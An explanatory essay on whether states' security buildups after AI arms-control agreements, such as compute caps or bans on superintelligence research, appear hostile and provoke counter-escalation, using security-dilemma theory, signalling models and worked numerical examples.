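# Is a security buildup after an AI agreement read as hostile, and does it provoke counter-escalation?

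## What an AI agreement covers and what counts as a security buildup

An AI agreement is a commitment between states to limit or govern how they build or use artificial intelligence. It rarely restricts anything else. The parties keep their armies and cyber units, continue to guard their own laboratories, and may spend more on all of these right after signing. Scholars of international relations have long studied how such spending affects relations between rivals, though they have focused mostly on warships and missiles.

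Suppose two states agree to limit how much computing power either can use to train an AI model. A year later, one of them doubles its cyber budget and adds fences, guards and tighter access controls to its data centres. None of this breaks the agreement, but the other government still has to interpret it. Its rival may be keeping thieves out, or it may be preparing to train a forbidden model in a building that inspectors will find hard to enter.

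A security buildup is a rise in military, cyber or protective effort that the agreement does not forbid, such as the new budget and the new fences. Counter-escalation is when the other state responds to the buildup it sees by arming in turn, breaking the cap or leaving the agreement.

### Four kinds of agreement

An incident channel is the least demanding kind of AI agreement. It is a standing line on which two governments can warn or question each other when an AI system causes trouble across a border, and neither has to give up weapons or chips to have one. It is a type of confidence-building measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that these measures aim to lower risk through transparency and cooperation and set no agreed limits. A state with only a channel can therefore ask about its rival's new cyber units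 but can't claim that they breach the agreement.

A rule on use restricts what a state may do with AI but not what it may build. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described such a rule in November 2026, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under this US–China understanding, no major military operation should start without human involvement. A state could comply and still buy ten times as many AI-guided drones.

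A cap on development limits the size of training runs, which most proposals measure in compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts a use of compute as large-scale if it would take thousands of high-end AI chips several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls restricting large runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a compute limit would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under it.

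A cap also needs verification, a way for parties to check that others are keeping the agreement. Fujimoto and Benz describe an example from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. No instrument can yet take a reading from an AI model that all sides would accept as proof that it's harmless.

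A ban forbids a whole line of work. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. It would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence, and it would allow no cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The draft bans research because a fixed cap restricts capability less as training becomes more efficient. On the trend the paper cites, the compute needed to reach a given capability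 falls threefold each year, so after three years a run at the legal limit would match one that takes 27 times as much compute today.

Even this strict draft puts its limits on chips, training and research. A party could observe them and still double its cyber budget.

### Five kinds of buildup

Spending on military AI pays for drones, targeting software and systems that help commanders make decisions, while general military spending pays for ships, troops and missiles that have little to do with AI. Much of the military AI money goes to the same companies that train the most capable models, which makes it harder for foreign observers to distinguish the state from the firms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts who wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension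 of American state power. A rival who thinks this way will count a private laboratory's purchases as part of the national effort.

Offensive cyber forces break into other people's networks to spy, steal or disrupt, while defensive forces keep intruders out of their own. A published budget may not separate the two. The skills also overlap, since an engineer who finds a flaw in widely used software can help repair it or exploit it.

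Protective security guards AI models, chips and data centres against theft, intrusion or sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and attacks on AI infrastructure among the acts the United States should try to deter. Guards and locks cannot hurt anyone abroad. But unlike new frigates, which do not help anyone train a model, they protect the building where a violation of a cap would happen. Under a cap, this connects them more closely to the forbidden activity than any other buildup.

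### Why a state that keeps the agreement may still build up

The most obvious reason for a security buildup after an agreement is insurance against cheating. Scher and colleagues expect each great power to assume that the other is hiding chips. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank critical of arms control, goes further in an occasional paper (NIPP 2026). It dismisses the idea that hostile opponents would limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and complains that Washington tends to keep honouring agreements long after opponents have stopped. A government that believes this will want forces in reserve whatever it has signed. Such insurance can also absorb most of a budget. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one percent of its national product, and that most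 of the money went on redundant systems for the worst conceivable contingencies.

A state's security buildup may be aimed at a third party rather than its treaty partner. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had made with the Soviet Union, in 2002, President George W. Bush publicly cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Third parties are also a concern in plans for AI agreements. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to catch up with the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he would let a signatory withdraw at four months' notice. A signatory worried about that country has good reason to strengthen its defences while the agreement still holds, and its treaty partner will see the buildup.

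A leader may also promise new programmes in areas that an agreement doesn't restrict, to win over generals, legislators and arms manufacturers who could block the agreement or make it politically damaging to sign. Jervis observes that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes cooperation especially hard, even for states satisfied with the status quo. This spending is aimed at a domestic audience, but other states see it too.

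Some states sign agreements in order to compete in areas the agreements don't limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates governments' aims in negotiations into disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. A state seeking advantage would accept limits where its rival is strong and move money and engineers into unrestricted areas. Under a compute cap, those could well be cyber operations.

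Rivals most fear that a security buildup is preparation for breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. For example, a state might expel inspectors on a Monday and have its chips running a forbidden training job by the end of the week. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft leaves this risk, because it lets existing chips keep running. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. Breakout can also be lawful. Finke notes that if an agreement has a fixed end date and AI developers don't expect it to be renewed, they could spend its final period preparing for when it expires.

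### Why an observer sees the spending but not the reason

A government can make the same security purchases as insurance or in preparation for breakout. Observers can see its budget, building sites and job advertisements, but its motive is known only to insiders and recorded in classified papers. Public explanations don't help much, since everybody knows that governments write them with rivals in mind. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States do this in its policy on deterring attacks on AI, with a detailed and largely classified framework for internal use and a short, deliberately less specific public posture to shape what adversaries expect.

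Even if the observer learned the motive, it might not last. Jervis argues that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to the same path. Patell and Guest think AI makes this problem worse, because an adversary may expect American intentions to harden as dominance comes within reach.

This uncertainty creates the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to become safer make another less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its sea lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. The Germans knew that Britain could threaten their colonies and shipping in every quarrel. When Germany built a large navy, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis calls this view half correct, because the German fleet was an anti-British instrument but the British overlooked their own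 navy's effect on others.

The security dilemma would nearly vanish if observers could tell defensive arms from offensive ones. How well they can do this is called distinguishability. A fort is the standard example of something defensive, because it can't advance into a neighbour's territory. But Jervis remarks that criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests. An aggressor also wants forts, to hold one frontier while it attacks across another, and in 1932 Germany claimed that the French border forts were offensive. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that when defence has the advantage, every kind of state buys defensive arms, so buying them no longer shows which states are peaceful. Likewise, if any sensible state would guard its data centres, a rival can learn very little about a state's intentions from the guards.

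A rival could learn something from a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it. Patell and Guest give the example of mobilising troops in a crisis, which is expensive enough to show that a government cares about the outcome. Showing peaceful intentions takes a different kind of sacrifice. A state that let foreign inspectors live inside its data centres would give up its chance to cheat unseen, which a state planning to cheat would be very reluctant to do. But openness can also harm honest states. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to prove that it complies but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. They regard the difficulty of striking this balance as the main obstacle to arms control.

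### Three links between a buildup and an answer

One state's buildup provokes another's in the way people fear only if the rival notices it, reads it as hostile and then responds. Any of these steps can fail, though people who tell alarming stories about arms races tend to assume all three. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a rival had an 80 percent chance of noticing the buildup, a 50 percent chance of then reading it as hostile and a 50 percent chance of responding if it did, all three steps would happen 20 percent of the time.

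A security buildup can be hard to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed AI agreements and examined what inspectors could find. Satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies would surely find more. But these figures apply only to large data centres, and satellites would not detect a new team of hackers in an ordinary office.

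Whether the rival sees a buildup as hostile depends partly on how it thinks conflicts start. The spiral model holds that arming frightens a state that only wants security, while the deterrence model holds that weakness tempts an ambitious one. It also depends on how many arms the rival thinks are enough for defence. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was right to be suspicious, but Jervis, who tells the story, warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others.

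A rival that sees a buildup as hostile may still not respond. Jervis argues that states that could survive being cheated have time to wait and need not match every increase in the other side's arms. He thought this applied to nuclear powers, since a state can offset an opponent's expensive pursuit of a disarming first strike by spending far less to protect its own missiles. A rival may also respond without seeing hostility, for instance when an air force uses a neighbour's new aircraft to get funding it already wanted.

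This is why a later rise on the other side does not by itself prove a reaction. Suppose that, a year after its rival doubled its cyber budget, the second state in the opening case raises its own by 30 percent. Its ministries may have settled the figure two years earlier, before the rival's increase. Both governments may be worried about the same third country or the same criminal gangs, or preparing for the cap to expire. Showing that the rise was a reaction would require knowing what the second state would have spent if its rival had done nothing, and no budget document records that. A flat budget does not rule out a reaction either, because the state may have responded by delaying inspections or moving chips out of sight.

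### What each kind of evidence can contribute

The United States and China have no known binding treaty that limits AI arms, so there is no record of how such a treaty fared after a buildup. The available evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the question.

Researchers use formal models to work out what rational states would do under stated assumptions. The models can show when a state benefits from responding to a buildup and when it benefits from staying in an agreement regardless, but not which assumptions fit the United States or China. Experiments and war games are better for studying how people interpret a rival's intentions, because a researcher can change one detail of the rival's arms and hold the rest fixed. However, players face no real consequences for misjudging those intentions. Spending data cover many states over many years and help show how states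 respond to buildups, subject to the causal problems just described, but they don't record what anyone believed.

Archives sometimes do contain one, so historical cases are the best place to observe all three links together. There are few such cases because, as Coe and Vaynman stress, successful arms control is exceedingly rare, and the states that signed agreements were not a random sample. Studies of proposed AI agreements can establish what would remain legal and what inspectors could see, but they contain no observed behaviour. The US–China record since September 2026 covers the right countries and technology, but only for a short period.

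## How theories of signalling and deterrence read a buildup

A government that cannot see why its rival is arming has to rely on a theory of what rivals usually want. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two such theories, which would lead to opposite interpretations of the same cyber budget. People who argue about arms races still tend to use one or the other.

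### Fear and ambition

In the spiral model, two states want only to be safe. One arms, the other becomes afraid and arms too, and the first, knowing that it meant no harm, treats this as proof of hostility and arms again. Poast (2021), in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"*, notes that Jervis borrowed from Lewis Fry Richardson, who did early mathematical work on arms races and thought they show what "people would do if they did not stop to think". According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, the first state wrongly expects pressure to improve the other side's behaviour, and when the behaviour gets worse, it concludes that the pressure was too mild.

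Suspicion can grow even when nobody means harm. Jervis quotes an exchange from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said the treaty threatened only aggressors, and that any nation claiming to be its target should recall the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one is chasing them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Both men assumed other countries knew the alliance was peaceful. Anyone who assumes this will take an objection as an admission of aggressive intent. In the same way, a government that thinks everybody knows its data-centre guards are there to stop thieves will find a rival's complaint about them very suspicious.

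The handout gives several reasons why governments make this mistake. Officials tend to think circumstances forced them to act aggressively, and they assume the other side knows this. Schoolbooks and speeches flatter the nation, so its citizens forget harm it has done that foreigners still remember. Leaders may also expect a threatened state to give in, and are surprised when it pushes back.

The deterrence model assumes a state that wants more than it has and looks for weakness. If a rival gives way, the state learns that threats work and makes further demands. By the time the rival stands firm, the state no longer believes its warnings and goes too far. Jervis is best known for explaining the security dilemma, yet he thinks that sensitivity to it misled the British in the 1930s. They assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the origins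 of the First World War. Jervis judges that their policy, which would have suited a Germany satisfied with the status quo, helped destroy Europe.

Supporters of deterrence theory would worry most about a party that signs an AI agreement and then lets its cyber defences weaken. A larger security budget would not worry them, because they think a rival with no aggressive plans has no reason to fear it.

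The two models differ on what the rival wants, and the rival's behaviour often won't settle the question. If it answers a new cyber budget with one of its own, a believer in spirals attributes this to fear and a believer in deterrence to an ambition that was there all along, so each feels confirmed. According to the handout, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is only testing whether others have recognised its aims. But some aggressors, like Wilhelm II's Germany, forget each act of aggression as soon as they have finished it. Conciliation may be safer with them, so one has to know how a rival sees itself as well as what it wants.

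The handout presents both models as accounts of mistakes. But Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. States that seek only security can compete and sour their relations just because neither can be sure of the other's motives, even if both reason well. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, also describes one kind of spiral in which a state knows that the steps it takes for its own safety will threaten others.

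A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reproduces, illustrates this reasoning in the case of railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving or worsening its position. The memorandum recommended building, which was reasonable for a government that could not know Russia's plans. Jervis objects that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. An arms agreement is meant to make that possible, but only for the things it covers.

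### Jervis's four cases

In Jervis's 1978 article, the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether defensive weapons and policies can be told apart from offensive ones, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. Combining these two conditions gives four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and arms races are likely | A state's arms add more to its own safety than they take from its rival's |
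| Observers can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay | Peaceful states are secure, and aggressors give themselves away |

Europe before 1914 came close to the worst case, at the top left. Jervis thinks that most periods of history looked more like the case at the top right, because fortifications made attack hard but armies could march out from behind them. In that case rivals learn little from the type of weapon, so they look at the amount, and even an amount that seems excessive may come from fear. Leaders' beliefs matter as much as technology. By Jervis's account, the European powers could have been in the safest case in the first decade of the twentieth century, with almost impregnable frontiers, if their leaders had understood the weapons available to them.

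Jervis wrote about forts, tanks and submarines, so placing cyber forces in the table takes some judgement. Offensive cyber units probably belong in the worst case. Jervis holds that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and an intrusion tool depends on surprise because the target can repair the flaw once it learns of it. For the same reason, outsiders don't get to inspect the tool, and a rival sees at most a headcount and a budget. States also study attack for defensive reasons. Jervis gives the example of anti-submarine research, where a state with missile submarines may want to know how an enemy could hunt them, but what it learns also helps it hunt the enemy's. Whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace is open to dispute. If they don't, offensive cyber units belong in the milder case at the top right.

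Defensive cyber work, such as repairing software and watching networks for intruders, is more like hardening a missile silo. Jervis calls hardening purely defensive because it doesn't make a first strike easier, and he recalls that some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. Glaser's test, which compares a world where both sides have a capability with one where neither does, supports the same conclusion. If both sides repair their software, both become harder to attack, whereas if both collect intrusion tools, both become easier to attack. Defensive cyber work therefore belongs in the safest case, provided the rival can distinguish it from offensive spending.

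A strong defence can still worry a state's neighbours, because it can make it easier for that state to attack or pressure them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once fortifications kept France out of Germany, the countries of Central Europe would feel very differently about their foreign policies.

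Once an agreement caps training, protective security belongs in the top row of the table, because guards protect an honest party and a cheat equally well. The column depends on how quickly a cheat could gain a decisive lead. If inspectors would notice a forbidden training run months before it gave the cheat an advantage, the other parties could respond in time and would have little reason to panic over added security. The same security would fall into the worst case if a cheat could gain a decisive lead within two weeks.

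### What the act of arming reveals

A state's willingness to pay for a force may reveal something about its intentions, even when the type of force reveals little. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending money they won't get back, for instance on mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home would punish them for abandoning. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to work out how the United States could get others to believe its promises to fight.

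In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then failing to act when a rival challenges them. They do better on average by tying their hands, but having that option makes war more likely. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost, those that a state pays in instalments and those that it can reduce. The monthly wages of a permanent guard force at a data centre would seem to be an instalment cost.

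Theories of signalling and deterrence mostly concern resolve, which is how far a state will go over something it cares about. A frightened state and an ambitious one can be equally resolved. A rival that sees a state double its cyber budget may therefore conclude that the state is serious, but still not know whether the state means to defend itself or to attack.

Military spending is also an unusual signal because it affects how a war would go. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that earlier models treated mobilisation only as a sunk cost. Troops cost money whether or not there is a war, but they also raise the chance of winning one. That makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down, so mobilisation both sinks costs and ties the state's hands.

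In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory and another, the challenger, may want it. The holder doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory on a scale from 0 to 1. In his worked examples, every value is equally likely. The holder arms first, and the challenger sees this and either leaves the territory alone or arms as well. If the challenger arms, the holder must give way, strike first or resist. If the holder resists, the challenger decides whether to back down or attack. Each side's chance of winning a war depends on its share of the combined arms.

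In one example, war would be very costly for the challenger. The holder arms lightly, spending 0.07. Any challenger that values the territory at 0.33 or more then spends 0.33, which is just enough to make the holder give way. Those that value it below 0.42 are bluffing and would back down if the holder resisted. Before the challenger moves, the holder puts the chance that it would fight at 58 percent. After seeing it arm, the holder raises that estimate to 87 percent and gives up the territory without fighting.

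In another example, war would do the challenger very little harm, and the holder spends 0.25. Challengers that care least stay away. Those that care most spend 0.50, and the holder gives way. Those in between spend less than 0.50 and fight. The chance of war is 19 percent at the outset and 30 percent once the challenger has armed. The challenger's biggest buildup is therefore its least dangerous. Uncertainty also causes much of the risk of war. If the holder had known that the challenger's value was 0.5, it would have spent 0.37 and the challenger would have backed off, but under uncertainty the two go to war.

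Slantchev concludes that mobilisation is a crude signal and hard to distinguish from preparation for war. His model describes a crisis over territory with no treaty in force, so his figures don't apply to a cyber budget passed in peacetime. The same difficulty would still arise, though, because a state arming as a warning does many of the same things as one arming to fight.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that a trustworthy state can prove itself to another if trustworthy states are willing to take more risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones are. A state that signs an AI agreement and leaves itself somewhat exposed is taking such a risk. A sensible government wants a later buildup because it makes the state less exposed. But on Kydd's reasoning, the buildup also takes away some of the reassurance that signing gave, because it reduces the risk that showed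 the state's goodwill.

### How an agreement changes what a buildup means

In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is an expansionist state, which would exploit an advantage even if it felt safe, and a 70 percent chance that it is a security-seeking state, which arms only because it fears others. The observer also thinks an expansionist rival would have a 90 percent chance of building up. How much a buildup should alarm the observer then depends on how likely a security-seeking rival would be to do the same.

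If that probability is 0.6, then out of 100 rivals like this one, 30 are expansionist, and 27 of those build up. The other 70 are security-seeking, and 42 of those build up. So 27 of the 69 that build up are expansionist, and seeing a buildup raises the observer's estimate that the rival is expansionist from 30 percent to 39 percent.

Suppose an agreement has led everyone to expect restraint, so a security-seeking rival would build up with a probability of only 0.2. Then 14 of the 70 security-seeking rivals build up, along with 27 expansionist ones, and the same spending raises the estimate that a rival is expansionist to 66 percent (27 of 41). If the agreement had allowed the buildup and the rival had announced it in advance, a security-seeking state might go ahead with probability 0.9, just like an expansionist one, and a buildup would leave the estimate at 30 percent.

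| What others had been led to expect | Chance that a security-seeking rival builds up | Estimate that the rival is expansionist, after a buildup | The same estimate, after no buildup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.6 | 39% | 10% |
| Restraint | 0.2 | 66% | 5% |
| The buildup itself, announced and allowed | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |

The observer responds to the buildup if it expects to lose more by waiting. Suppose it loses 5 units by responding and 10 by being unprepared against an expansionist rival. If the chance that the rival is expansionist is 39 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 3.9, so the observer waits. At 66 percent the expected loss rises to 6.6, and it responds. The threshold is 50 percent, so of these buildups the observer responds only to the one that defied an expectation of restraint. An agreement can therefore make the same spending look worse than it otherwise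 would, or make it harmless, depending on what the agreement led others to expect.

Announcing a buildup makes a rival's restraint less informative, as the last column of the table shows. Holding back lowers the estimate to 5 percent when everyone expects restraint, but an observer learns nothing from it when everyone expects the spending. But expecting restraint also produces false alarms. Of the 41 rivals that built up despite that expectation, 14 were only seeking security. An observer that responds to all 41 is therefore wrong about a third of the time, and those cases could start a spiral.

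An expansionist rival that expects a buildup to provoke a response may delay building up. If its chance of building up falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while a security-seeking rival's stays at 0.2, a buildup raises the estimated probability that the rival is expansionist to only 39 percent. Restraint also becomes much less reassuring, because a rival that holds back still has a 27 percent chance of being expansionist.

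Believers in spirals and believers in deterrence would also weigh the losses differently. Jervis argues that the main loss from reacting quickly and severely is the forgone gains from cooperation and the greater danger of needless races and wars, rather than the price of the arms. If that adds 2 to the loss from answering, the observer should wait until its estimate passes 70 percent, so it would not answer even the buildup that raised the estimate to 66 percent. A believer in deterrence would add the extra loss to waiting, because a state that does nothing may look weak and invite the next demand. Adding 2 to the loss from waiting instead lowers the threshold to 30 percent, so the observer would answer at 39 percent. Jervis doubts that looking weak matters quite so much between nuclear powers. He notes that states can show resolve in many ways and that rivals mostly ask how firm a state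 will be in a particular dispute.

The terms of an agreement have the most influence on governments that are still unsure and little on those that have already decided. An observer who starts at 60 percent is above the original threshold before any buildup, and announcing the buildup does not bring him below it. One who starts at 10 percent reaches only 33 percent, even if the agreement had led him to expect restraint.

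A costly signal, such as admitting resident inspectors to data centres, can reverse much of the suspicion a buildup creates. Suppose a security-seeking rival would admit inspectors with probability 0.5 and an expansionist one with probability 0.1. If the buildup has raised the estimated probability that the rival is expansionist to 66 percent, admitting inspectors lowers it to 28 percent, provided the two decisions are otherwise unrelated.

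### Whether leaders reason this way

Few leaders calculate probabilities, but they do make rough judgments about what is likely. Without such judgments, this kind of analysis would be pointless. Jervis observes that states pay special attention to actions they believe a state content with the status quo would not take.

At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused Japan a fleet of heavy cruisers 70 percent the size of its own and insisted on 60 percent. The Japanese spokesman argued that the extra ten percent would make an American attack possible, so by insisting on it the Americans would seem to want to keep that possibility. He was judging a rival's motives by asking what a peaceful state would need. There is also some evidence that politicians notice costly signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) reports a survey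 experiment in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of Israel's parliament judged resolve.

Leaders may reason soundly about a buildup and still start a spiral because their estimates are wrong. An observer that underestimates how much it threatens others can't see why a security-seeking rival would want to arm. It might put the chance that such a rival would arm at 20 percent when it is really 60 percent. After seeing a buildup, it would then think the rival was 66 percent likely to be hostile, while a better-informed observer would say 39 percent, and it would respond when it should have let the buildup pass.

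Vague agreements cause similar trouble. *Deterrence and Perception* warns that deterrence can misfire when two sides hold different beliefs about how much a punishment would hurt or how likely it is. Two parties can also interpret their agreement differently. Suppose one believes the text plainly allows new guards and cyber units, while the other thinks both sides promised restraint in spirit. The first expects the other's estimate to be 30 percent after the buildup, but it is 66 percent.

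A harsher objection is that uncertainty forces states to assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes (2020) attribute this view to offensive realists, who expect competition even between states that mean each other no harm. An observer that treats every rival as certainly expansionist expects to lose 10 by waiting and 5 by answering, so it answers every buildup, whatever the agreement led it to expect. Other scholars reply that peaceful states should be able to find signals that sacrifice enough to be credible but not so much that they are too risky to send. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory to advance the dispute. Even an observer that assumes the worst won't always arm. If it would lose only 4 by being caught unprepared, because it could recover in time, it would do better to wait than to lose 5 by answering, even against a rival that was sure to exploit it.

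### Whether today's intentions will last

The numbers above are for a rival whose motive is fixed, but governments change, and the forces they build often outlast them. Jervis discusses this problem in connection with the "Schlesinger Doctrine", an American policy of the 1970s that called for the ability to carry out limited nuclear strikes on selected targets. Even if the Soviet Union were sure that the American government of the day lacked the desire or the courage to use these forces for expansion, it had no guarantee about later ones.

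Suppose, in the illustration, that a security-seeking rival has a one in five chance of turning expansionist while its new forces are still in service. The buildup that raised the estimate to 39 percent then implies a 51 percent chance of eventually facing an expansionist rival, just over the original threshold for responding. The announced buildup implies 44 percent, still below the threshold. An expansionist government could also become less expansionist, but a cautious observer may not count on that. So a buildup that reveals little about present motives can still give an observer reason to respond.

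Jervis concedes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful, but he thinks the warning it can provide meets a significant part of a state's need to protect itself against future threats. Warning helps only if a new government would need time to become dangerous. New guards at a data centre need not frighten anyone if a later government would still have to spend a year visibly assembling chips before it could cheat. But a team that repairs software this month could be breaking into a rival's networks the next, and inspectors at the data centres would see nothing unusual.

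## When models say an agreement survives a buildup

A government that fears what its rival may become can still keep an agreement with it, as long as each side would lose more than it gained by cheating. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two sides does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both prefer complying together to cheating together. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (2013) lists arms levels among the issues scholars have described this way.

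### Patience and temptation

Two states that play the game only once will both cheat. But an agreement lasts for years, so a state that cheats now has to consider how its rival will respond later. Let T be what a state gets in a year by cheating while its rival complies, R what it gets when both comply, and P what it gets when both cheat. Suppose that once either state cheats, both cheat from then on. Let δ be the value a state puts on next year compared with this one. At a δ of 0.8, a gain next year counts for 80 percent of the same gain today.

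Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T now and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.50. If a buildup makes cheating less rewarding and lowers T to 4, the threshold falls to 0.33. If a buildup instead prepares for breakout and raises T to 7, the threshold rises to 0.67.

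Both states have to meet the condition, and the same purchase can reduce one state's gain from cheating while raising the other's. Suppose one state puts new locks, guards and network defences around its data centres. Its rival can no longer steal its models to speed up a forbidden project, so the rival's T falls to 4. But the defences would also protect the first state from sabotage if it started a forbidden training run, so its own T rises to 7. If both states have a δ of 0.6, the purchase makes a stable agreement unstable, because the first state now does better by cheating. If both have a δ of 0.8, the agreement survives.

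Protection can also weaken an agreement by making its collapse less harmful to the builder. If good defences raise the builder's payoff for mutual cheating from 1 to 2, the builder's threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67, even though T is still 5.

The formula assumes that the rival responds within a year. If a cheater can keep its advantage for n years before the rival responds, δⁿ has to reach the threshold. With a δ of 0.8, a state would comply as long as its rival could respond within three years in the original case, four years after the defensive buildup, and one year after the breakout buildup.

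δ reflects both a state's patience and how likely it thinks the agreement is to last. A state that cares about next year as much as this one, but thinks the agreement has a 20 percent chance of collapsing anyway, has a δ of 0.8. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, even though the risk of collapse might seem to make an unsettled government a poor treaty partner.

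### Mistaken alarms

States sometimes mistake compliance for cheating. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 2011, first printed in 1985) lists several sources of uncertainty in arms races, including deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control. A party to an agreement therefore has to decide how much suspicious behaviour to tolerate.

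Suppose inspectors raise an alarm in 60 percent of the years in which a state cheats and in 10 percent of the years in which it complies. If a single alarm ends the agreement for good, a compliant state can expect it to last about 10 years. With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.8, complying yields an average of 2.43 a year, with early years weighted more heavily, and constant cheating yields 2.18. The state therefore complies, but false alarms lower its average from the 3 it would otherwise get.

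A more tolerant rule might end the agreement only after alarms in two successive years. An honest state could then expect the agreement to last 110 years. But a state that cheated every year could do so for 4.4 years on average before the agreement ended, instead of 1.7. Its average payoff would be 3.25, compared with 2.94 from complying. It could raise that to 3.97 by cheating until an alarm sounded and then complying until a year passed without one. NIPP blames Washington's tolerance of violations on a wish to protect the arms control process.

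A temporary suspension works better than either rule. If each alarm suspends the agreement for five years, complying is worth 2.58 and cheating brings no advantage. The table shows how long the suspension needs to be for each buildup.

| Effect of the buildup | Threshold for δ with perfect detection | Threshold with these errors, if one alarm ends the agreement | Suspension needed when δ is 0.8 |
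|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating less rewarding (T = 4) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 2 years |
| No change (T = 5) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 5 years |
| Breakout prepared (T = 7) | 0.67 | 0.87 | None is long enough |

A buildup can undermine an agreement even if T stays at 5 and neither state becomes more tempted to cheat. New guards and cyber staff may look suspicious. If they double the rate of false alarms to 20 percent, the threshold for δ rises from 0.71 to 0.83, and an agreement between two states with a δ of 0.8 would fail.

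More accurate monitoring doesn't always help at first. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) study a game in which one side acts and the other sees the act imperfectly before responding. The second side sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one, but never the reverse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that, for some parameter values, conflict is most likely when signals are moderately accurate.

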